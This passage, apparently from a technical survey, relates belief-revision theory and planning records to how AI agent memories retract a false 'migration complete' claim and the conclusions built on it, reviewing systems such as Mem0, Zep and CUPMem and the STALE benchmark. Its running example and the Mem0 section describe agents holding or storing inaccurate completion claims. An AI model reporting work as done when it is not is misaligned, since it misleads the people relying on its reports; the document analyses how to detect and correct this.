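A belief q survives contraction by p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p alone. If the agent ranks R above A1, this rule removes A1 and keeps R. That is the right outcome here because the exit code is in the log, while A1 is only a convention about how programs behave.

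The agent has to supply the ranking itself, though, and the usual advice on ranking can mislead. Gärdenfors proposed protecting beliefs that explain a lot, so laws of nature generally outrank single facts. Because A1 looks like a law and R is a single fact, an agent that followed this advice mechanically would keep A1 and deny an exit code it had observed.

Another guideline is to lose as little information as possible. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, interprets this as dropping the belief whose removal brings down the fewest others, and knew of no truth maintenance system that did so. This would be a bad rule for completion claims, because the amount of work that rests on a claim is no evidence that the claim is true. An agent that has built a day's work on M would lose a great deal by giving M up, even if M were false.

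### How B can survive without M

The agent believes B (the billing job may read the new table) only because it believed M. AGM does not guarantee that the agent gives up B when it gives up M.

Alchourrón and colleagues build contraction from remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply the belief to be removed. The agent selects the best remainders and keeps only the beliefs they all share. This method is called partial meet contraction. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that the operations it produces are exactly those that satisfy the six contraction postulates.

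Suppose the agent has beliefs only about M and B. K is then everything that follows from "M and B", and contraction by M leaves two remainders. One contains B and its consequences, and the other contains "M if and only if B" and its consequences. The agent can select either remainder or both.

| Selected remainders | What the agent keeps | After it adds ¬M |
|---|---|---|
| The one with B | B | It still lets the billing job read the new table |
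| The one with "M if and only if B" | M if and only if B | It believes that the billing job may not read the new table |
| Both | If M then B | It has no view about the billing job |

All three outcomes satisfy every postulate. The agent should choose the last, because B has lost its support but nobody has shown it to be false. But K contains no reason to prefer that outcome. K would be the same set of sentences if the agent had believed B because it had tested the new table separately, and in that case B should stay.

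Hansson, in *Coherentist Contraction*, proposes as a minimal requirement that contraction should leave a coherent set of beliefs coherent. In his example, someone believes that he posted a letter and that a colleague in Buenos Aires has read it. If he gave up only the belief that he posted the letter, he would still believe that the colleague had read it. An agent that keeps B without M is in the same position.

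A suitable entrenchment ranking can produce the right outcome, because retracting M also removes B if "M or B" is no more entrenched than M. But whoever sets the ranking must already know that B came from M, and must change the ranking if B later gains independent support.

### Belief bases

A belief base lists only the beliefs that an agent holds independently, and the agent's other beliefs are derived from these. The base for the migration might contain R, A1, L (the ledger agrees with the monthly total), and four conditionals: if M then B, if M then D, if B then T, and if L then T. D is permission to drop the old table, and T is the claim that the monthly total is right. M, B, D and T follow from this base but are not in it.

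To contract by M, the agent finds each minimal set of entries that implies M, called an M-kernel, and removes at least one entry from each. Here the only kernel is {R, A1}, and the agent removes A1. M, B and D no longer follow, but T still follows from L. The agent doesn't have to search for conclusions to retract, because it never stored them. Kernels serve much the same purpose as the environments in de Kleer's labels.

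This works only if derived beliefs stay out of the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives his belief about Smith from his belief about the party and his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

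Most agents' notes are like Abe's beliefs. A progress file that lists "migration complete", "billing may use the new table" and "safe to drop the old table" on separate lines doesn't record that the last two depend on the first, so they stay in the file when the agent retracts the first.

### When giving up a belief and regaining it should not cancel out

Recovery can make an agent believe a false completion claim again after retracting it. Suppose the agent believes that the script copied all the orders, then learns that the log it read came from a rehearsal. It now doubts that the script copied any orders, so it contracts by "the script copied some orders". Later it finds one order in the new table and adds "the script copied some orders" back. Under Recovery, it must again believe that the script copied all of them.

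The cause is the conditional "if the script copied some orders, it copied all of them", which nobody would think of writing down. K contained it while the agent believed that the script had copied all the orders, because a conditional with a true conclusion counts as true in this logic. Recovery forces contraction to keep that conditional, so the false completion claim returns as soon as the agent sees one copied order.

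The encyclopedia gives a counterexample of the same form. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. They then give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. If they later learn that George is a shoplifter, the recovery postulate requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

Belief bases avoid this. If the base contains only "the script copied all the orders", contraction by "the script copied some of the orders" removes that entry and leaves the base empty. Adding "some" back then adds only "some". Base contraction instead satisfies a condition called Relevance, which also prevents needless losses. When an agent gives up a belief p, it may remove an entry only if some set of its old entries includes all the surviving ones, does not imply p, and would imply p if the entry were added.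 In other words, the entry must have helped to support p.

Logicians have also looked for a contraction operation on closed sets that does not satisfy Recovery. A leading candidate is Rott and Pagnucco's severe withdrawal, but it ties unrelated beliefs together. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, either giving up the belief about the car would remove the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse. The encyclopedia still describes the search for a plausible alternative as open.

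### Whether an agent should store its reasons

The trouble with B is part of an older dispute between foundations and coherence theories of belief. On a foundations theory, an agent should hold a derived belief only if it has a reason that traces back, without circles, to basic beliefs. Truth maintenance systems are the standard example. On a coherence theory, a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs, and the agent should change its beliefs as little as possible. AGM is the standard example.

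Gärdenfors argued against storing the reasons for beliefs. He claimed that storing and updating reasons takes too much computation, that people rarely remember why they believe things, and that reasons are redundant because an entrenchment ranking sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct them. Doyle summarised and answered these three arguments in 1992.

Doyle replied that a ranking that preserves information about reasons takes at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves. The migration example supports him, because each time B gains or loses an independent source of support, somebody has to know about that source and change the position of "M or B" relative to M. He also argued that the two sides disagree less than they think. His program was designed to change as few beliefs as possible, and when it chose which assumption to give up, it sorted the candidates, which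 roughly amounts to computing an entrenchment ranking. He regarded storing reasons as the most direct way to put the coherence approach into practice.

The argument from human memory is weak for software agents, which can keep complete logs. An agent also has to explain its mistakes to the people it works for, which is much easier if it has stored the reasons for its beliefs.

In 1994 Alvaro del Val proved that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, meaning that with suitable inputs each can represent any pattern of belief change the other can. But the proof does not give an agent the right ranking, or show that keeping a ranking up to date is as easy as recording that B came from M.

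A belief base separates basic beliefs from derived ones, but it relies on logic, rather than recorded reasons, to determine which entries support which conclusions. A language model's conclusions seldom follow from its notes by strict logic. The base for the migration worked because it included "if M then B", which is a dependency link written as a sentence.

Shapiro found in 1998 that almost no publication on belief revision or truth maintenance cited work from the other field. He pointed out that two sets of belief revision postulates amounted to chronological backtracking, which truth maintenance systems were originally meant to replace.

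### A wrong record and a changed world

So far, the agent has been correcting a mistake about a world that stays the same. But M may instead have been true and later become false, for example because customers kept placing orders in the old table. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that this kind of change requires a different operation, which they named update.

Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two backups exists, the nightly or the weekly, but not which. If somebody looks and finds the nightly backup, the agent should conclude that there is no weekly backup. If somebody instead makes a new nightly backup, the agent knows that a nightly backup exists, but the weekly one may exist too, since making one backup does not remove another.

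The new sentence in both cases is "the nightly backup exists", which contradicts nothing the agent believed. Vacuity therefore requires the agent to keep its belief that there is exactly one backup. Keeping that belief is correct if the agent learned the new sentence from an inspection, but not if a change made the sentence true.

Katsuno and Mendelzon explain the difference between revision and update through possible worlds, the complete ways things could be. Revision selects, from the worlds where the new sentence is true, those closest to the agent's beliefs taken together. Update changes each world the agent considers possible to make the sentence true and collects the results, so a world with only the weekly backup becomes a world with both.

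The distinction determines which past records and actions need attention. Suppose the agent finished copying at noon on Monday and the billing job ran that night. If M was never true, the record for Monday is false and Monday's bills may be wrong. If M was true until customers placed more orders on Tuesday, Monday's record and bills need no correction, and only beliefs about Tuesday onwards need to change. The dates on the missing orders would show which of these happened, but the gap of 600 orders alone does not.

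AGM doesn't represent time, so the agent has to date its own records. If M stopped being true on Tuesday, adding that end date to its record is enough, but if M was never true, the record was wrong from the start.

### When the order of evidence matters

AGM describes a single change, which takes a belief set and one new sentence and produces another belief set. But an agent rarely learns everything at once, so after each change it needs a new ranking for the next one. The basic postulates do not provide that ranking.

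Even with a fixed ranking, agents that receive the same information in a different order can end up with different beliefs. *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration*, by Johnson and Shapiro, gives an example about Cleopatra's children. An agent believes that she had a son and that she had a daughter. It then receives two further statements, that she had no children and that she had a child. It ranks the four beliefs, from strongest to weakest, as "a child", "no children", "a son", "a daughter". It can reject new information that conflicts with a stronger belief.

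If "no children" arrives first, the agent drops its beliefs about the son and the daughter. When "a child" then arrives, the agent drops "no children" and is left with only "a child". If "a child" arrives first, it is consistent with the son and the daughter, so the agent keeps all three beliefs and rejects "no children" when it arrives.

Johnson and Shapiro score the results by giving each belief twice the weight of the next weaker one, here 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first order leads to a base that scores 8 and the second to one that scores 11. Their remedy, reconsideration, keeps a copy of every basic belief the agent has ever held and picks the consistent subset with the highest score. In the example, it restores the beliefs about the son and the daughter, and it gives the same result whatever order the beliefs arrive in.

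Checking every old belief would take too long, so their algorithm follows recorded conflicts:

1. When the agent drops a belief, find the conflicts it was part of, and queue any weaker beliefs that the agent had dropped because of them.
2. Take the strongest belief in the queue. If it conflicts with nothing, or only with weaker beliefs, restore it and remove those weaker beliefs.
3. Repeat for anything that these removals may have freed, until the queue is empty.

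The agent can stop at any point and still have a consistent base at least as good as the one it started with.

In the migration, suppose the agent accepts a count of 9,400 as accurate and drops A1, then learns that the count ran on an out-of-date copy. Ordinary revision removes the belief that the count was accurate but leaves A1 out, even though nothing now conflicts with A1. Reconsideration finds the old conflict and restores A1, so M, B and D follow again. Doyle's program could do the same, but it needed the objection in M's justification, whereas reconsideration needs only a record of the conflict and a ranking.

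Johnson and Shapiro's way of restoring old beliefs differs from Recovery because it depends on whether the reason for dropping a belief still holds. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to Recovery in which a reader believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then gives up both beliefs after learning that her source was a novel. When a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery would restore both beliefs, which would be wrong because the book is still a novel. In Johnson and Shapiro's version, the only objection to the restored beliefs was a statement that the agent no longer believes. A closed belief set keeps no record of why a belief was dropped.

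Reconsideration needs a strict ranking of all basic beliefs. Johnson and Shapiro call this unrealistic for real applications, though they report a proof that covers looser rankings, provided these still identify the weakest belief in each conflict. Reconsideration also suits beliefs about a fixed state of affairs better than beliefs about a changing one. If two sub-agents inspect the same table, the agent should reach the same conclusions whichever reports first. But if one sub-agent drops the table and another restores it, whether the table exists depends on the order of those events.

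### A memory for AI agents that claims to satisfy the postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies this theory to Kumiho, a memory system for language-model agents. Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a series of unchangeable revisions, and a movable tag marks the current one. The belief base is the content of all the tagged revisions. To revise a belief, Kumiho adds a revision and moves the tag to it. To contract the belief base, it removes the tag or marks the item as deprecated, which should hide the item from ordinary searches.

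The proofs use a simple formal language whose basic sentences are triples of an item, a property and a value, such as (colour preference, summary, "warm tones"). The language can join triples with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but the running system does no logical inference. Every triple is logically independent of the others.

Park claims to prove K∗2 to K∗6 for revision, along with Relevance and a similar condition called Core-Retainment for contraction. Park leaves open K∗7 and K∗8, which concern revision by "p and q" and would require an entrenchment ranking. Kumiho violates Recovery by design, for much the same reasons as other belief bases.

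Success holds by construction, since the new revision contains the new belief. Consistency is almost automatic, because a list of independent triples cannot contradict itself. But this independence undermines the proof of Vacuity (K∗4). In Park's main example, a user who preferred warm tones now prefers cool tones, and Kumiho replaces the old triple with a new one. This is sensible, but it violates Vacuity, which requires the agent to keep both triples because they are compatible in the formal language. Park argues that Vacuity does not apply to a similar change, from blue to black as a favourite colour, because the new belief contradicts the old. The formal language cannot express that contradiction, and Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things it cannot express.

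The proof of Relevance also has a gap. If one revision contains several beliefs, contracting by one removes them all. Park concedes that putting one of the others back would not restore the contracted belief, but argues that sharing a revision makes them relevant enough. The postulate, however, requires each removed belief to help imply the contracted one, and independent triples cannot do this. The proof works if each item holds a single belief. Kumiho supports this but does not do it by default.

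The more serious limitation for the migration is that the postulates do not address beliefs that depend on a retracted one. If M, B and D are separate items, with dependency links from B and D to M, contracting by M removes only the revision that contains M. B and D stay in the belief base, as Abe's belief about Ms Smith did. Kumiho has a function that follows the links and lists B and D for review, and the agent then decides what to do about them. This function is the most useful part of the design for retracting a completion claim, but the proofs do not cover it because Park's formal model keeps the function's results separate from the belief base.

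The proofs also do not cover what a search returns. After the user's favourite colour was corrected from blue to black, a query for it returned both revisions, with the old value, blue, scoring 4.70 and the new value, black, scoring 3.27. Kumiho relies on an instruction telling the agent to prefer the newer memory.

Park also ran 49 automated tests of the postulates, and Kumiho passed them all. The tests included ten rapid revisions of one item and a chain of four dependent items. They check that the software performs its operations as Park intended, but passing them cannot correct an error in a proof, and they do not measure whether an agent acts better.

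The main results come from two benchmarks of conversational memory. On LoCoMo, Kumiho scored 0.447 for word overlap with the correct answers to 1,540 questions, and refused 97.5% of 446 questions designed to elicit invented answers. Park attributes the refusals to belief revision, arguing that the memory contains only what people discussed, but a memory that never revised anything could also contain only what people discussed.

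LoCoMo-Plus tests whether a system remembers an old remark that is relevant to a new one but shares no words with it, such as a decision to quit sugar when the user later mentions desserts. Kumiho scored 93.3% on the benchmark's 401 cases, against 45.7% for the best published alternative. The benchmark's creators got a result in the mid-80s when they ran Kumiho themselves. An earlier version had scored 61.6% on 200 cases. Park credits the improvement mainly to extracting events from conversations and storing guesses about when each memory might become relevant. These changes help the system find memories but don't address how to withdraw them.

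Park acknowledges that a system can answer LoCoMo's questions without detecting contradictions, replacing beliefs or following dependencies. Park calls a benchmark that combines question answering with revision "the critical missing evaluation". In the migration example, such a test would involve correcting M and then asking the agent whether it may drop the old table.

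## How current agent memories handle a fact that changes

Developers of agent memory design mostly for conversations, and their usual example of a changing fact is a user who moves to another city. In the migration, the correction "the script copied only 9,400 of the 10,000 orders" would likewise arrive as a message to store. Storing it may or may not change M (the script copied all the orders). It may also fail to change B (the billing job may read the new table) and D (the agent may drop the old table), which are stored in separate records.

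### MemGPT and the agent's own edits

*MemGPT*, by Packer, Wooders and colleagues, borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The system, since renamed Letta, divides the model's prompt into fixed instructions, a small block of notes called the working context, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the prompt, it keeps every message in "recall storage" and longer texts in an archive. When the prompt is about 70% full, the system warns the agent to save anything important. When the prompt is full, the system removes perhaps half of the queue and updates a running summary to include the removed messages.

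The agent decides when to edit its notes. In one example, a user mentions a boyfriend called James and later says they have broken up. The agent calls a function that replaces "Boyfriend named James" with "Ex-boyfriend named James".

The same function can correct M, if the agent calls it. It changes only the text the agent specifies, so B and D stay as they were. If B and D are also in the working context, the model receives them with the corrected M on every call and may detect the problem. If they are in the archive, the model receives them only when a search returns them. Recall storage also keeps the original message, with M's old wording, indefinitely, and "migration complete" can pass from one summary to the next because the system writes each summary partly from the previous one.

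### Mem0's change from overwriting to adding

In Mem0, a separate process decides what to store. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model extracts facts from the latest pair of messages. For each fact, the system looks up the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update a memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. M would almost certainly be among the ten, and the model would update or delete it. B and D might be too, but a count of 9,400 contradicts neither, so the deletion rule would not apply to them.

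Mem0 dropped this procedure in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates sometimes erased key information and that deletions removed facts that would have mattered later. The new version only adds memories. According to Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, it still looks up ten related memories, but only to avoid storing duplicates. It then extracts the new facts in one model call, stores them, and links memories that mention the same people or things. M and the correction are therefore both stored, and a search can return both.

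The redesigned Mem0 also stores statements by the agent, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", "with equal weight", whereas the old version often ignored them. On LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory, its score on questions about what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2. Storing the statement helps if the agent did book the flight. But nothing in the published pipeline checks the statement against a tool result, so if the agent didn't book the flight, Mem0 now preserves a false completion claim that the old version might well have dropped.

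On BEAM, a test with a million tokens of history, the new version scored 64.1 overall but 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its weakest category. The following month, Mem0 added a feature called Temporal Reasoning, dated 13 May in its *Platform* (2026) release notes. As Mem0 describes it, memories about the same ongoing fact share a "state key", and when a new state replaces an old one, the system gives the old one an end date. For questions about the present, the system then ranks current facts higher. Similarity of meaning still affects the ranking more than whether a fact is current, and the system never filters out old facts. Mem0 plans to flag conflicting memories but does not do so yet.

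How Mem0 would handle M depends on M's wording. "The migration is complete" is an ongoing state, so Mem0 could give it an end date, although that would suggest the migration had been complete until the count. "The script copied all the orders" is a past event, so it would have no end date to set, because state keys cover only states, relationships and preferences. D is a different fact with a different key, and it stays current either way. The optional Memory Decay setting could even raise D's rank, because Mem0 designed it to boost recently used memories, and an agent preparing to drop the table would keep looking D up.

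### A-MEM and notes that change their neighbours

*A-MEM* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. Each note holds the original text, a timestamp, links to other notes, and keywords, tags and a description written by a model. When a new note arrives, the system finds the existing notes most similar to it. A model selects which of these to link to the new note, based on shared attributes, and may rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. A rewritten note replaces the earlier version. The agent retrieves the notes most similar to its query, usually ten.

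The correction would probably be close to M, and the model could add the gap to M's description, though it doesn't rewrite M's original text. If D is also close enough to the correction, the model could update D's description too. A capable model might then add a warning to D, even though D doesn't contradict the correction.

The same mechanism can also spread the error. When M first arrived, the model may have changed the descriptions of neighbouring notes, for instance by tagging a note about the old table as obsolete. That tag depends on M, but A-MEM has overwritten the earlier version and its notes have no field for why a description changed, so a reader can't tell which tags to restore.

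### Zep and facts with dates

Zep is a commercial memory service that runs on an open-source engine called Graphiti. The paper *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph with three layers. The bottom layer holds raw messages, called episodes. The middle layer holds entities and the facts that connect them, and the top layer holds summaries of clusters of entities. Each fact can carry four times: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system invalidated it. Zep's current *Context Graph overview* still describes a graph of facts, relationships, source episodes and changes over time.

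When a message arrives, Zep extracts entities and facts and merges duplicates. A model then compares each new fact with existing facts of similar meaning. If two facts contradict each other and their date ranges overlap, Zep always prioritizes the newer information and sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. The agent reads the facts with their date ranges, along with summaries.

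For M, the result depends on which date Zep extracts for the 9,400 figure. If Zep dates it to the copy itself, at noon on Monday, M ends at the moment it began, which is right for a claim that was never true. If Zep dates it to a count on Wednesday, M appears to have been true for two days, and Monday night's bills appear correct. Katsuno and Mendelzon treated revision and update as two separate operations, but here the choice between them depends on how a model interprets a date in a message.

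D contradicts nothing, so it keeps an open-ended date range. The cluster summaries may also continue to include M for a while, because Rasmussen and colleagues describe updating them when a new entity joins a cluster, not when a fact ends.

Zep links each fact to the episode it was extracted from, and the links work in both directions. If the agent had stated M, B and D in one message, somebody who found that M was false could follow the links from M to that message, and from there to B and D. But the links show only that the facts share a source. They would also lead to L (the ledger agrees with the monthly total) if the same message mentioned it. If the agent worked out D in a later session, D links to the later message, and nothing connects it to M. Rasmussen and colleagues left these links out of their experiments.

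### Related records and derived records

These systems record different kinds of connections, and only the last kind in this table shows what an agent should reconsider when M fails.

| Connection | Example | What it records | Does it lead from M to D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | A-MEM's links, Mem0's shared entities | Two records concern similar things | Sometimes, along with much that doesn't depend on M |
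| Time | Mem0's state keys | Two records give successive values of one fact | No |
| Contradiction | Zep's comparison of facts | Two facts cannot both hold at once | No |
| Source | Zep's links to episodes | Which message a fact came from | Only if both came from the same message |
| Derivation | Doyle's justifications | One belief rests on another | Yes |

Searching by topic can find a dependent record when it shares a subject with the correction. For example, if the correction is that 600 orders exist only in the old table, a search would probably return D, which also mentions that table. A model given both records can then infer by common sense alone that dropping the table is unsafe.

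K, the permission to send the monthly bills, mentions neither tables nor copying, so a search based on the correction would find it only if the memory were so small that the search returned nearly everything. The agent could search again from each record it found, going from M to B and then from B to K, since B and K both concern billing. But that would also return every other note about billing, and each round would add more records unrelated to M.

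Even if the agent finds conclusion B, it can't tell from B's text why it believed B, so a better search won't help it decide whether to withdraw B. The agent must have stored its reason when it reached the conclusion, as Park's Kumiho allows.

Some designs try to keep false claims out of memory. The name of *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* recalls Doyle's term, but the system checks content before storing it and puts contested content in a separate bin. That would help with a claim that already looked doubtful, but M was supported by an exit code and nobody contested it at the time.

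### What STALE tested

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested in *STALE* whether assistants notice, without being told, that a new statement has made an old one out of date. They wrote 400 scenarios and hid the two statements in each among up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation.

In a Type I conflict, the old and new statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute affects another, such as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

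Each scenario comes with three questions. A direct question asks whether the old statement still holds, for example whether the user still commutes by bicycle. A misleading question assumes the old statement is true, for example by saying that the user rides every day and asking for a bicycle maintenance plan. A practical question mentions neither statement and asks for a commuting plan for the week. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

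| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | Mem0 | Zep | A-MEM | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, direct | 92.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 91.0 |
| Type I, misleading | 30.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Type I, practical | 71.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 |
| Type II, direct | 69.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
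| Type II, misleading | 14.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Type II, practical | 55.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always gave the right answer when asked directly about a Type I conflict, but when a question assumed the old state, it usually answered as if that state still held. An agent's prompt to itself can contain the same kind of assumption, as in "Now that the migration is complete, what is left to clean up?"

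The scores for Mem0, Zep and A-MEM are weak evidence about those systems today. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and most scored close to GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. The model alone also had an advantage, because Chao and colleagues fit the history into its context window by removing unrelated conversations and always keeping both relevant ones.

Their analysis of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, found that when new information arrived, the three most similar records included the relevant old one in 60.5% of cases. But LightMem identified only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update. In most cases, the search found the outdated record and the model left it unchanged.

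Type II conflicts resemble the problem of B and D, except that the assistant did not infer one fact from the other. The cyclist told it about both the commute and the broken leg. A model with enough common sense could solve these cases from the text alone, but whether B rests on M depends on how the agent reasoned earlier. Some cases also require a bold guess. In one, a user living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there, though the user might just be on holiday.

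### How CUPMem looks for affected records

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that searches by kind of fact as well as by wording. It files each memory in a fixed scheme of domains, each divided into slots. When a new session arrives, CUPMem does the following:

1. Extract the changes that the session implies.
2. Collect the active memories in the slots that a change directly touches.
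3. Ask a model which other slots the change is likely to affect, and collect the memories there too.
4. Add a limited number of memories from a search of the whole store.
5. Have a model judge whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the matter unknown.

When the agent later reads its memory, it treats active records as current and stale ones as history. If a slot's value is unknown, the agent is not allowed to use the old value instead.

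If the scheme had slots for a table's contents, the source of billing data, and permission to delete, a change in the first should lead the model to examine the other two. CUPMem could then find D even if D shared no words with the correction. It could also mark B as unknown, which is the right status once B has lost its support.

But the model in step 3 predicts what usually depends on what. It would probably miss an unusual dependency, such as a ledger check that took its figures from the new table. Its predictions also wouldn't reflect whether the agent had tested the new table separately, so it might withdraw B when B was still justified.

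CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains were on misleading questions, probably because CUPMem had withdrawn the old record before anyone asked. It did much worse on practical questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system beat it. Withdrawing D would stop an agent from citing D, but the agent would still have to remember the missing orders when planning its next step.

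### Keeping several conclusions with probabilities

All of these systems store M as a plain statement. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that this makes errors reinforce themselves. For example, if an agent sees an online service time out a few times, records that the service has failed, and avoids it from then on, it never finds out that the service was only busy.

Their system, BeliefMem, keeps several candidate conclusions about each attribute, each with its own probability, and shows them to the agent together. A new candidate starts between 0.7 and 0.9. If a later observation supports a candidate with probability *p*, and the model rates the strength of that evidence as *s*, the new probability is

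*p′* = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), 0.99).

If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the old candidate drops to 0.25, and BeliefMem archives its earlier value.

Suppose M starts at 0.8, and the row count lowers it to 0.25 and adds "600 orders are missing" at 0.9. The agent now sees both conclusions and that the second has much more support. M's value can rise again if the count turns out to be faulty. In one test, Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in the memory of an agent doing simulated household tasks. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a version that stored single conclusions.

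The formula treats each observation as independent evidence, though. If the agent reads "migration complete" in its own handover file and BeliefMem counts that as new evidence of strength 0.7, M rises from 0.25 to 0.775. The correct conclusion drops to 0.25 because the file supports M, which competes with it. Doyle's program would not count the file as new evidence if someone had recorded that the file's claim came from M.

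BeliefMem also doesn't follow links from claim to claim. Each record refers to its evidence, but a contradiction affects only candidates for the same attribute. Whether the agent may drop the old table and how many orders the script copied are different attributes, so D would keep its high probability.

### Tying a claim to a version of its source

OpenWiki, a LangChain tool that writes and maintains software documentation, stores more about the reasons for a claim. The agent that writes a page must list the page's factual claims and the lines of code that support each one (Francis, 2026, *Building Self-Correcting Memory in OpenWiki*). For instance, the claim "failed tasks are retried three times by default" points to twelve lines of a particular file. OpenWiki also records the version of those lines.

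Before each wiki update, a program compares the recorded versions with the current code and flags a claim as stale if its lines have changed. This takes no model calls, so it can cover thousands of claims. A stale claim may still be true, so when the agent reads a page with stale claims, it checks them against the code and renews or corrects them. Any claims it doesn't check remain flagged.

Francis replayed a series of changes to a codebase with and without this mechanism and classified 2,000 claims from each run. Outdated claims fell from 3.5% to 0.5%, and claims that had never been true fell from 0.7% to zero. The second drop may come from requiring the agent to name supporting lines, which makes it less likely to make something up.

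OpenWiki would not have caught M, because comparing versions only detects claims whose source has changed. M was false from the start, and its source, a log line recording that the script returned exit code 0, never changes.

OpenWiki doesn't follow links from claim to claim either, because the evidence for each claim is a place in the code rather than another claim. If the agent had cited the same log line for M and D, a change to that line would flag both. But if the agent corrected M after a row count, D would still look up to date. This limitation matters little for software documentation, because an agent can check almost any claim directly against the code. It can't check D that way, because no line of code shows whether it is safe to drop the old table.

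## How plans and progress files record finished steps

An agent might never store D (the agent may drop the old table) as a separate memory. Often, dropping the table is the next step of a plan, and the agent does it because the earlier steps are ticked off. Starting in the 1970s, planning programs also recorded what each step made true and which later steps needed it.

### Preconditions, effects and causal links

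Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote the planning program STRIPS for the robot Shakey and published it in 1971. STRIPS describes an action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action, and its effects, which are what the action makes true or false. For example, copying the orders has the precondition that the old table exists and the effect "all orders copied". The database will drop a table even if the copy is incomplete, so "all orders copied" is a precondition of the drop only if whoever writes the plan makes it one.

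A causal link connects a producer, a condition and a consumer. David McAllester, who surveyed truth maintenance in 1990, and David Rosenblitt used such links in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991). The migration has three between its steps:

- copy the orders → all orders copied → switch the billing job
- copy the orders → all orders copied → drop the old table
- switch the billing job → billing reads the new table → drop the old table

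The planner also has to protect each link. If another step empties the new table to run a test, that step must not run between the copy and the drop. It has to run before the copy, because the user still needs the orders after the drop.

When the copy turns out to be incomplete, the first two links fail, so neither the switch nor the drop has the support it needs. The third link still holds because billing does read the new table, but the drop needs both conditions. A check of the monthly total against the ledger has no link to the copy, so it keeps its support.

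### Deciding where to resume

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, arranged this information in a triangle table. Each row lists the conditions a step needs, and the columns show where each one comes from. This simplified version leaves out effects that nothing later needs.

| | True at the start | From the copy | From the switch | From the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
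| Copy the orders | Old table exists | | | |
| Switch the billing job | | All orders copied | | |
| Drop the old table | Old table exists | All orders copied | Billing reads the new table | |
| Goal | | All orders copied | Billing reads the new table | Old table gone |

Shakey's execution program, PLANEX, resumed from the last step whose kernel was true, rather than from the last ticked step. A step's kernel is the set of conditions in its row and all the rows below, except those that the step itself or a later one would produce. If all the conditions in the kernel are true, the plan should work from that step onwards.

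Suppose the agent has already switched the billing job when it learns that only 9,400 orders arrived. The kernels for the goal, the drop and the switch all contain "all orders copied", so they fail. The kernel for the copy contains only "old table exists", which is still true, so PLANEX would repeat the copy. If that succeeded, the kernel for the drop would hold, and PLANEX would skip the switch because billing already reads the new table. If the agent had dropped the old table before anybody counted the orders, no kernel would hold and the agent would need a new plan.

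But PLANEX checked these conditions against a stored model of the world. If an exit code of 0 had put "all orders copied" into that model, PLANEX would have dropped the table. Kernels also concern only the rest of the plan, so they give no reason to correct bills that have already gone out.

### Repairing the plan

*A Validation-Structure-Based Theory of Plan Modification and Reuse* (Subbarao Kambhampati and James Hendler, 1992) uses similar records to modify plans. Each record, called a validation, lists an effect, the step that produces it, the condition it satisfies, and the step that needs that condition. Together, the validations form the plan's validation structure. When circumstances change, the paper's program, PRIAR, looks for conditions that have lost their support or never had any, and for effects that no longer serve a purpose.

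In the migration, PRIAR would find that the copy no longer supports the switch or the drop. It could keep both steps and add a task to make "all orders copied" true, and a planner would then add steps to copy the 600 missing orders. If the user instead decided to keep the old table, PRIAR could remove the drop and any step that only prepared for it. A truth maintenance system has no equivalent of this second repair, because a belief doesn't lose its support when nobody needs it.

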